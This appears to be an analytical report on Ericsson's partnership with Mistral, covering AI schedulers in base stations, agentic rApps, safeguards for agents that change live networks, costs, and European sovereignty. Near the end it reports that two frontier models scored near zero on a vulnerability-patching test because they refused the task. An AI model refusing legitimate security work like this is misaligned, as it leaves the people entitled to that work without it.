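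The strength of the model also matters for the partnership with Mistral. The open-weight GPT-OSS was competitive on NVIDIA's easier tasks in April. On the harder problems, Aït Aoudia and colleagues found that smaller models needed more rounds, produced clearly worse algorithms, and often failed to implement the good ideas they generated. A search costs $2,500, so Ericsson would have little reason to accept a weaker model just to save on fees. It might still want a model that runs on its own computers, because researchers have to keep an invention confidential until the company has applied for a patent. The two companies could use NVIDIA's published code to test in a few days whether a Mistral model is strong enough for this kind of search.

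## AI in operating telecom networks

Ericsson already sells AI for running live networks, and operators' trials of it have gone fairly well. The measured gains come mostly from neural networks that do one job inside a base station. There is much less evidence of gains from language-model agents, the kind of AI that Ericsson and Mistral are developing for Ericsson's own engineers. None of the company texts and trade reports discussed below links Ericsson's products for live networks to Mistral's models.

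### Milliseconds and seconds

A 5G base station divides time into slots, which last 1 millisecond in the basic setting and 0.5 milliseconds in a common setting for mid-band spectrum. For each slot, a program called the scheduler decides which phones send or receive, on which frequencies and at what data rate. With 0.5-millisecond slots, it does this 2,000 times a second for each cell.

Suppose a language model needs three seconds to read the latest measurements and answer. In that time, 6,000 slots pass and a car at 60 kilometers per hour moves 50 meters. At 3.5 gigahertz, a signal can go from strong to weak within about 4 centimeters, so the answer would be based on conditions that no longer exist. Running many copies of the model would produce more answers per second, but each would still take three seconds.

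Even on faster chips, a language model would be too slow. At 1,000 tokens a second, it takes a millisecond to produce one token, which is already two slots, and it has to process its input first. The underlying problem is the amount of arithmetic. A typical language model needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so the 22-billion-parameter Codestral needs about 22 billion per token. A neural network with 10,000 parameters needs about 10,000 for its whole answer, which a base station's processor can finish in microseconds.

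An rApp has far more time. Its control loops take a second or longer, according to *Accelerating Autonomous Network Optimization*, a description of Ericsson's rApp service by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. An engineer who wants to know why a cell has been slow since morning can easily wait thirty seconds for a diagnosis. A language model can also influence scheduling indirectly, by choosing a goal such as better service at the edge of a cell, or by writing the scheduler's code in advance, as NVIDIA's agents did in simulation. The scheduler then runs thousands of times a second without waiting for the model.

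When it launched the agentic rApp service, Ericsson (2026) said that its existing optimization software makes more than 100 million AI inferences a day across 11 million cells. That is about nine inferences per cell per day, compared with 172.8 million slots.

### Neural networks inside the base station

In June 2026, Ericsson introduced AI in RAN, a software subscription that puts AI models into radios and basebands (the processors that run a base station). Ericsson's *The RAN gets smarter* (2026) describes models designed to produce results within microseconds. The first features include steering radio beams and estimating a phone's location.

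Operators have tested the AI-native Scheduler for Link Adaptation much more than the other features. It uses a neural network to predict the quality of each phone's connection and picks the data rate accordingly, whereas the older method follows fixed rules. The scheduler is a specialized model, not a language model, and it can't explain a fault or plan a repair.

| Operator | Spectral efficiency | Download speed |
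|---|---|---|
| Bell Canada | up to 10% higher | up to 20% higher |
| T-Mobile US | close to 10% higher | up to 15% higher |
| SoftBank, best results | up to about 25% higher | up to about 50% higher |
| SoftBank, average of all locations | about 10% higher | about 10% higher |

*Results of live tests of Ericsson's AI scheduler.*

Spectral efficiency is the amount of data a network carries in a given amount of spectrum. If a cell carries 500 megabits per second, a 10 percent gain lets it carry 550 without new spectrum or radios.

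SoftBank (2026), published jointly with Ericsson in August, is the most informative source because it gives averages as well as best cases. The best improvement in download speed was 50 percent, five times the average, so an operator that planned its network around the best case would gain far less than it expected. SoftBank chose the requirements for the test areas, Ericsson trained the model on real network data and tuned it, and the two companies evaluated it together. They compared it with "conventional technology" but did not state how many locations they tested or how well they had tuned the older method.

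That tuning could matter a lot. In NVIDIA's simulation, an AI-written controller beat a carefully tuned rule-based method by only 3.4 percent. The two results aren't directly comparable, but part of a 10 percent gain could come from replacing settings that nobody had adjusted for years. Traffic also changes from day to day. A convincing trial would switch the feature on and off in the same cells at comparable hours and publish the results for every cell.

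T-Mobile has run the largest trials for which Ericsson has published gains. They began in early 2025 and spread to markets including Los Angeles, New York and Salt Lake City, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson*. Ericsson (2026) reported in May that the larger-scale results matched those from earlier, more limited tests. That is encouraging, since gains often shrink when a product is used outside the places where its makers tuned it. Ericsson again used the rule-based method as the baseline, and did not report the number of cells or the spread of the results. De Looper, in *Ericsson AI in RAN*, called the results "vendor figures from a friendly trial" and advised caution about the upper end. Telecompetitor's *Ericsson Holds Successful Test of AI-Native Link Adaptation* noted that Ericsson had also published no details of the Bell test.

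More operators have tried the feature since. Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* describes a July test in Madrid. Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN gets real*, writes that the Australian operator Optus reported gains in link adaptation and coverage prediction, while South Korea's SK Telecom warned that such features are hard to extend across equipment from several suppliers. In October, Tomás (2026) wrote in *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* that AT&T and Verizon had also reported better throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage from AI features.

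About 15 customers had live deployments or trials by September, but that number doesn't separate paying users from companies that were only testing. A better sign of adoption is the November estimate by Erik Ekudden, Ericsson's chief technology officer, that about 60,000 network nodes run AI-RAN software. IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* reports this estimate and Ekudden's claim of gains of 20 to 25 percent. It also cites the trade site Light Reading, which put the gain at around 10 percent for the same number of base stations, and found no Ericsson document that reconciles the two figures.

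Ten percent is the safer figure. It matches SoftBank's average and T-Mobile's result, and *Ready AI-RAN value in custom ASICs, says Ericsson* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Ericsson's chief executive, Per Narvinger, cited it in October. Ekudden may have been adding up several features or describing favorable conditions. Companies rarely publicize failed trials, so the true average across all operators could be somewhat lower. Still, several operators have found similar gains on their own networks, and they would have little reason to keep using software that made them worse.

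### Agents that diagnose and plan

The agentic rApp service combines language models with more specialized models. AWS's *Agentic AI for RAN optimization*, written by staff of both companies, describes a supervisor agent that runs on Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to AI models. An engineer can ask it "What needs fixing?" in ordinary language. The supervisor then calls other agents, each connected to its own rApp.

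The first agent uses more than 60,000 performance indicators to look for cells that behave unusually. It sorts problems into 20 classes using clustering, which groups similar cases, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognizing patterns. Another agent chooses the cause from up to 20 possibilities for each class. The supervisor can then call an optimizing agent to propose a remedy, such as tilting an antenna further down to reduce interference with the next cell. The language model mainly coordinates the work and explains the results, while the specialized models do most of the measuring.

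AWS doesn't name the language model in either description or indicate that it is Mistral's. It could be, since Bedrock offers models from many developers, including Mistral. Le Maistre mentioned the rApp service and the Mistral agreement in the same article but didn't connect them.

Vivo, the Brazilian operator that was first to test the service, has about 103 million connections, according to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*. Its size makes it a demanding place for a trial, but the launch announcement contains no results from Vivo. Elmo Matos, a director at the company, said only that it would test applications and "explore" the service. Ericsson designed the service to work with other suppliers' network controllers too, though a spokesperson told TelecomTV that their support for the necessary interface varies.

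For the service, AWS reports 98 percent accuracy, 54 percent faster resolution of problems in cells, 75 percent less time and effort, 43 percent faster downloads in cells with problems, and a 4 percent gain in spectral efficiency. It attributes these figures to experience with more than 60 operators. Vivo was the first to try the agentic version, so most of this experience must come from Ericsson's older optimization software. The figures therefore show little about what the language model adds. AWS also claims that agents cut the time for analysis and decisions by 80 percent, but gives neither a baseline nor a method.

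Even the 98 percent accuracy figure is hard to interpret, because on its own it doesn't show how many alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cells have a fault, and the detector correctly classifies 98 percent of the faulty cells and 98 percent of the healthy ones. It finds 98 faults but also raises 198 false alarms, so about two out of three alarms are wrong. Ericsson's detector may do much better, since AWS mentions a step that reduces false alarms.

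The 43 percent figure may also partly reflect recoveries that the software didn't cause, because cells that are performing unusually badly often recover on their own, for instance when a crowd goes home. A fair test would leave some of these cells alone and compare them with those the software treated.

Verizon uses Ericsson software nationwide to adjust coverage and steer traffic between cells. IEEE Techblog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* points out that the companies didn't disclose the area, duration, baseline or method behind the largest gains they reported.

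Ericsson is also adding language-model agents to the software operators use to run their business, including billing. *Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack* (de Looper, 2026) describes a design Ericsson presented in June 2026, in which agents handle customer journeys, pricing and network changes based on a single stated goal. De Looper calls the design a "blueprint", a plan that does not show the product works. Ericsson built its earlier tools for creating such agents on Amazon Bedrock, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson revamps its OSS/BSS with AI using Amazon Bedrock as a foundation* (2025), which also names poor data as an obstacle to training agents for telecom companies.

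### Surveys by companies that sell AI

Survey results are much more positive than the results of agent trials. In NVIDIA's fourth annual survey of the telecom industry, 90 percent of respondents said AI was helping to increase annual revenue and reduce costs, and 89 percent planned to spend more on it in 2026. Sbeglia Nin cited these results in an article on the Mistral agreement but did not give the number of respondents, their employers or the exact questions.

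"Helping" can mean a saving of 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and the 90 percent could combine people who saw higher revenue with people who saw lower costs. A company can also save money with a customer service chatbot without using AI in its radio network, so the result is little evidence about the agents Ericsson sells.

NVIDIA sells the chips on which much of this AI runs, so it benefits if operators believe that their competitors are already profiting from AI. This could affect which questions it asks and who replies, even if the answers are true. Suppose NVIDIA had invited 10,000 people, half of whom had seen a benefit from AI. If 18 percent of that half replied, but only 2 percent of the other half, 900 of the 1,000 replies would be positive. The survey would show that 90 percent had benefited, although the true share was 50 percent. A larger sample with the same response rates would have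 the same error.

The 89 percent figure is a little easier to believe, because people usually know their employer's budget plans better than the return on its past spending. But higher spending doesn't show that the earlier spending worked, since companies also spend more on things that haven't worked yet.

In a survey commissioned by Ericsson, the consultancy Analysys Mason questioned 50 large operators in January 2026. *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (Van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026) reports that 58 percent were at level 2, or partial autonomy, on the industry's scale, and only 14 percent had reached level 3. At level 4, a network runs itself under human oversight, and at level 5 it needs no people. Yet 94 percent of the operators planned to use agents to coordinate several rApps within two years.

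With 50 operators surveyed, the 58 percent figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, even if the sample was random. The sponsor also has an interest in optimistic answers about rApps, so the modest figures for today's networks are more credible than the plans. Those figures are consistent with a 2025 industry survey, cited by AWS, that places most operators at level 1 or 2. The 94 percent figure shows that Ericsson has a market for its agents but doesn't measure whether they are ready.

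### Letting an agent change a live network

An agent that changes network settings has to meet a much higher standard than one that only writes diagnoses, because its mistakes can cut off phone calls, including emergency calls, rather than just waste an engineer's time.

The common target of 99.999 percent availability, or 5.26 minutes of downtime a year, gives a rough idea of how reliable an AI agent must be to change network settings. Suppose an agent makes ten changes a day to one cell, or 3,650 a year, and each bad change takes the cell down for ten minutes until somebody reverses it. To meet the target, at most one change in about 6,900 can be bad. If software detects the failure and restores the old settings within 30 seconds, bad changes can be about 20 times as frequent, or one in about 350. The real requirement is stricter in both cases because power cuts and broken hardware also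 use up some of the 5.26 minutes.

If an AI agent repeats a mistake across a thousand cells, the result is far worse than a thousand unrelated mistakes spread over a year, because phones can't switch to a neighboring cell that has also failed. Operators can limit the damage by having the agent change a few cells first, then wait before changing more.

Antenna tilt shows how safeguards can work together. Equipment often stores the tilt in tenths of a degree, so an agent that wants to move an antenna from 3 to 4 degrees must enter 40. If it enters 4 by mistake, it sets the tilt to 0.4 degrees, and the antenna would point almost at the horizon and interfere with distant cells. A check for valid values would accept 0.4 degrees because it is a legitimate setting, but a rule limiting each change to 2 degrees would block the change.

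An operator can also try the change in a simulated copy of the network, often called a digital twin. The copy would show the signal spreading into other cells before any customer noticed. GENESIS, the system that added features to a 5G network, used a similar sequence of simulation, laboratory equipment and real radios. But the reliability of a simulated test depends on how accurately the copy models the real network. Ericsson reports 90 to 95 percent accuracy for its coverage predictions, which is useful for planning but would still leave many wrong predictions across a large network. A change that looks harmless at night may also cause trouble in the morning rush hour, so the operator has to keep monitoring the network after the test.

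Different rApps can also make conflicting changes. One might tilt an antenna down to reduce interference while another raises its power to restore the lost coverage. According to AWS, Ericsson's automation platform, which connects the rApps to the network, resolves such conflicts before they take effect. The platform also lets the operator decide which data an rApp may see and which changes it may make. On the Amazon side, Ericsson can require approval for risky operations such as configuration changes, and a log records the agents' decisions and the tools they used.

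Human approval is optional in this design. AWS also describes changes that reach the network "with or without human supervision", and some operators already let software make changes unsupervised. An engineer at a large North American operator told Analysys Mason that when a site goes down, software tilts the neighboring antennas to fill the gap and "we just let it run". This task is reasonable to automate because engineers can define it narrowly, test it in advance and reverse it easily.

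People could not approve every change. AT&T's network technology chief, Yigal Elbaz, said AI already makes about 700,000 changes a day in the company's network, according to IEEE Techblog's *Network X Americas*. Checking each one for a minute would take almost 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Elbaz did not attribute these changes to language models, and simpler software probably makes most of them. Operators will have to save human approval for unusual or far-reaching changes and rely on fixed limits for the rest, or reviewers will soon approve requests without reading them.

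In November 2026, RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* described Ericsson's collaboration with the Australian operator Telstra on systems that plan, validate and carry out network changes safely. De Looper had pointed out in June that Ericsson said little about how operators could oversee its agents or undo their actions. AWS had described approvals and logs around the launch of the rApp service in February, which covers part of this, but it gave no figures for how often an agent proposed a harmful change, how many of those the safeguards stopped, or how quickly the network recovered from the others.

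## Money, computing power and European control

Ericsson runs its agentic rApp service on Amazon's cloud, but it chose Mistral for agents that will help its own engineers. It has never fully explained this choice. Some of its motives are fairly clear from company accounts, Mistral's pricing and the two companies' other deals, but others remain guesses.

### What Ericsson gains

The customized Codestral is the only publicly described gain, and the description comes from Mistral, the seller. Control over proprietary code was probably also a motive, an inference based on the Ericsson code review team's earlier decision to rule out an outside tool for security reasons. Mistral reports that the consulting firm Capgemini chose Mistral's models partly because it could host them itself to meet strict privacy rules. Capgemini also needed support for old programming languages, since some of its clients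 run applications that date from the 1980s.

A company that keeps its own copy of a model also decides when the model changes. Salamanca told VentureBeat about companies whose products crashed because a new version of a closed model gave longer answers than the old one. The same could easily happen in code translation, where scripts have to separate a model's code from its explanations. Ericsson would want to choose when to make such changes during a migration that takes months.

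In February, the companies promised faster software delivery but said nothing about costs. Ericsson had already cut its research and development expenses by 8.6 percent before the partnership was announced, from SEK 53.5 billion in 2024 to SEK 48.9 billion in 2025, the latest full-year figure. A further drop in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that Mistral's models save money.

Ericsson remains under pressure to cut costs. According to trend.at's *Ericsson mit Gewinneinbruch im Quartal* (2026), net profit in the third quarter fell by about half to SEK 5.8 billion, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a large one-off gain from selling the American company iconectiv. But Narvinger also warned that rising component costs would probably squeeze margins in 2027. If language models reduced the cost of writing software, the savings would offset some of the damage to operating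 profit.

Savings might not show up in Ericsson's accounts. In the company's *Annual Report 2025*, Ekholm wrote that that year's job cuts made room for investment in areas such as defense and autonomous networks. If Ericsson similarly moves engineers freed from old code to other work, its research budget could stay flat while the company gets more done.

### How Forge is paid for

Salamanca described three kinds of fees to VentureBeat. Customers pay for a license to Forge, and can also pay for data services, which include collecting, cleaning and generating training data, and for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's staff. Customers can train on Mistral's computers or their own. If they use their own, Mistral charges nothing for computing, but they still have to pay for the chips and electricity.

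Ericsson's terms are secret, so these prices are invented. Suppose the license costs SEK 10 million a year, two embedded scientists cost SEK 3 million each, and Ericsson spends SEK 4 million on its own computing. The total would be SEK 20 million, about 0.04 percent of Ericsson's research budget. If an engineer costs SEK 1.2 million a year, the project breaks even when it saves 17 engineer-years. It would also break even if it spared 34 engineers the six months of onboarding that Salamanca mentioned. Even five times this price would be small for Ericsson, which would probably spend more on the time its experts need to prepare data and check translations.

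Salamanca said that when customers train on their own machines, "we don't see anything" of their data. That claim is about where the data is stored and processed, but an embedded scientist who helps choose training examples or investigates a failed translation would presumably see some of the customer's code. Ericsson can limit this with access rules and confidentiality agreements, though it is hard to combine the strictest privacy with the most hands-on help.

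Ericsson also faces some risk of being locked in to Mistral. At its launch, Forge worked only with Mistral's own models, although Salamanca said that support for other open models was planned. Ericsson could continue using its customized Codestral after a dispute with Mistral if it keeps the model's parameters and the contract allows it. Retraining the model without Forge would take more work. The training data and parity tests, which may be the most valuable things the project produces, would be easier to take elsewhere.

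### What Mistral gains

Mistral's best-documented gain from the partnership is a well-known customer. Mistral has used Ericsson's name to promote Forge in the press and on a customer page. It has few public results to show, so it needs such customers, especially when selling to cautious manufacturers and governments.

Having Ericsson as a design partner also gives Mistral a hard test of its platform. Mistral can sell what it learns about the method to other customers, but not Ericsson's code. It already offers code modernization as a service, with the Fortran migration as its showcase. Mistral says it trained its largest model, Large 4, in the same environment that Forge customers use, so an improvement made for a customer could also help its own models.

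It is fairly safe to infer from how Forge is sold that Mistral AI earns revenue from Ericsson, though probably a modest amount. Mistral AI says it supports more than 125 large companies, and at the invented prices above, Ericsson would pay it SEK 16 million (roughly €1.4 million) a year.

Mistral depends much more on investors for now. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the company's valuation nearly doubled in a year, from €11.7 billion to more than €21 billion in September's €3 billion round. But the new figure includes the €3 billion raised. Without it, the company was worth about €18 billion, 54 percent more than after the previous round. The money is meant to pay for research, computing capacity and expansion, and no single customer contract is likely to be large enough to cover much of that.

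### Five kinds of control

Mistral calls its products "sovereign" AI, by which it means that the customer's data stays inside the organization, the models can be changed, the computing is private, and the finished systems can be audited. This definition doesn't cover who makes the chips or which country's laws apply. A company can have full control of its data but very little control of its supply of chips.

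Ericsson can keep its code inside the company by hosting Mistral's models itself, which is the strongest part of Mistral's offer. This protection doesn't depend on Mistral being French, because Ericsson could also self-host an American or Chinese open-weight model.

A supplier can't switch off a model whose weights the customer has already downloaded, but a license can still restrict how the customer uses it. Mistral released the first Codestral in 2024 under a license that ruled out use in commercial production without a separate agreement, while its Small 4 model of March 2026 has the much more permissive Apache 2.0 license. The rights to Ericsson's customized version depend on an unpublished contract.

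**Computing sites.** Mistral is adding computing capacity in Europe, including in Sweden, Ericsson's home country. On February 11, eight days before the Ericsson deal, Datacenter Forum (2026) reported that Mistral and the Swedish company EcoDataCenter had announced a €1.2 billion investment in a data center in Borlänge, in central Sweden. EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate it, and Verdict's *Mistral AI to invest $1.4bn in Sweden data centre* gives 2027 as the expected opening. Ericsson had no announced role, and the timing may be a coincidence. The site could eventually be useful for training jobs too large for Ericsson's own machines.

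In May 2025, Ericsson and several other Swedish companies announced plans for an "AI factory", a shared computing center for training specialized models and running them at scale. The center makes Ericsson less dependent on Mistral's data centers, and it could also run Mistral's software.

Europe has the least control over chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. Nvidia is also a Mistral shareholder, and the two companies agreed in March to develop an open base model together. If the United States restricted exports of such chips to Europe, Mistral could keep using the machines it has installed but would struggle to replace them or add more.

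Ericsson is in a stronger position inside its base stations because it designs its own chips for them. According to Blackman, Narvinger defended that strategy in October but left open the use of GPUs. Ericsson's software already supports processors from other companies. None of this helps with training a large language model, which needs a very different kind of machine.

**Law.** Mistral offers a European deployment of Large 4 that it operates itself under European law, without other digital service providers. This matters because American authorities can order an American cloud company to hand over data it stores in Europe. Running a model on Ericsson's own computers in Sweden would also avoid relying on an American cloud company. But Ericsson's American operations must obey American law wherever the model comes from.

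Mistral's foreign shareholders are a smaller concern than the chips, because minority shareholders don't normally decide where a company stores its customers' data. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad, co-led Mistral's latest round. The American investors include Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Salesforce's venture arm. Still, Samsung, which competes with Ericsson, also holds a stake, and that is a good reason for Ericsson to keep its code on its own machines.

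### How good are Mistral's models?

European control of a model is less valuable if the model is much weaker than the alternatives. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* (roughly, "Has Mistral already lost, or has it found a new position?") describes Mistral as clearly behind in the race to build the best language models, but suggests it may find its market elsewhere.

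Large 4, which Mistral previewed on October 6, 2026, narrowed the gap. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It scored 61.7 percent on DeepSWE, 59.4 percent on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 28.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 4, all tests of coding or related work. Its average of 49.8 percent put it ahead of two strong Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max.

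In a blind comparison, professional annotators rated code written by five models on a scale of 1 to 5. Large 4 came second with 3.74, well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (4.22) and slightly ahead of the Chinese models GLM-5.3 (3.60) and Kimi K3 (3.59). The comparison left out OpenAI's models and the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which Mistral did include in a cybersecurity test. Since then the leaders have moved further ahead. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra first and second overall in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

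Large 4 is therefore among the best open-weight models, though not among the best overall. But in the cybersecurity test, it scored 82 percent at reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. An equipment maker has to find the flaws in its own products, so it may prefer a weaker model that will do this work.

The Next Web reported in late October that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, so companies can now download the model. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, about 45 times as much as the 22 gigabytes for the 2024 version of Codestral. It does only a little more than twice as much arithmetic for each token, but it needs a whole server of modern GPUs, whereas Codestral fits on one. For millions of lines of routine translation, Ericsson might use the small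 customized model first and use the large one only for the code that fails its tests.

### Is Ericsson becoming a "sovereign supplier"?

Le Maistre called the partnership a strategic step towards Ericsson becoming a sovereign supplier of telecom AI to operators in Europe. That would require operators to receive AI that Europeans control, but the agents planned with Mistral are for internal use, and the AI that operators can buy from Ericsson often runs on American clouds.

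| Partner | What the partner provides | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Customized models and agents | Ericsson's engineers |
| Amazon | Cloud and AI models for the rApp service; the coding agent Kiro | Operators; Ericsson's engineers |
| Google Cloud | Joint development of a core network sold as a service | Operators |
| Intel | Joint work on 6G and cloud-based networks | Ericsson's researchers, later operators |
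| IBM | IT services around Ericsson's business software | Operators |

*Some of Ericsson's technology partnerships.*

Ericsson's partnership with IBM concerns the software that operators use for tasks such as billing, according to RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson – IBM Partnership for CSPs' Efficiency and Competitiveness* (2026), an interview sponsored by Ericsson. Ericsson is also extending a long-standing relationship with Intel, and IEEE ComSoc lists their earlier joint work on radio access and core networks. Neither partnership overlaps much with the tasks given to Mistral, but Amazon's Kiro does, so any exclusive rights Mistral has must cover a narrower task, such as translating the in-house language.

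Nokia has committed much more heavily to a single AI partner. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest $1 billion in Nokia, which is adapting its radio network software to run on Nvidia's chips. The adaptation changes the product Nokia sells, and the investment gives Nvidia a direct interest in Nokia's success. Ericsson and Mistral have announced no investment as part of their partnership and, so far, no product for operators. Ericsson announced the partnership in the same week as projects with Amazon, Microsoft, Mastercard and the University of Toronto. It could become important to how Ericsson develops software, but it isn't central to the company's strategy the way Nvidia is to Nokia's.

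In the annual report, Ekholm, Ericsson's chief executive at the time, called full digital sovereignty an "elusive notion" and argued that Europe should accept its interdependence with the United States and similar countries, and try to lead in applications. Ericsson also wants to be seen as a "domestic champion" in the United States, India and Japan. It made 35 percent of its 2025 sales in the Americas and 30 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, so it has commercial reasons not to present itself as a supplier for Europe alone.

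Le Maistre's reading could still be right. Ericsson could build a Mistral model into its rApps and let a European operator run everything on its own computers. The operator would then control its data and model, but not the chips. A first sign would be Ericsson announcing a product that works without an American cloud and naming Mistral as the source of its language model. As of early December 2026, Ericsson has announced no such product.
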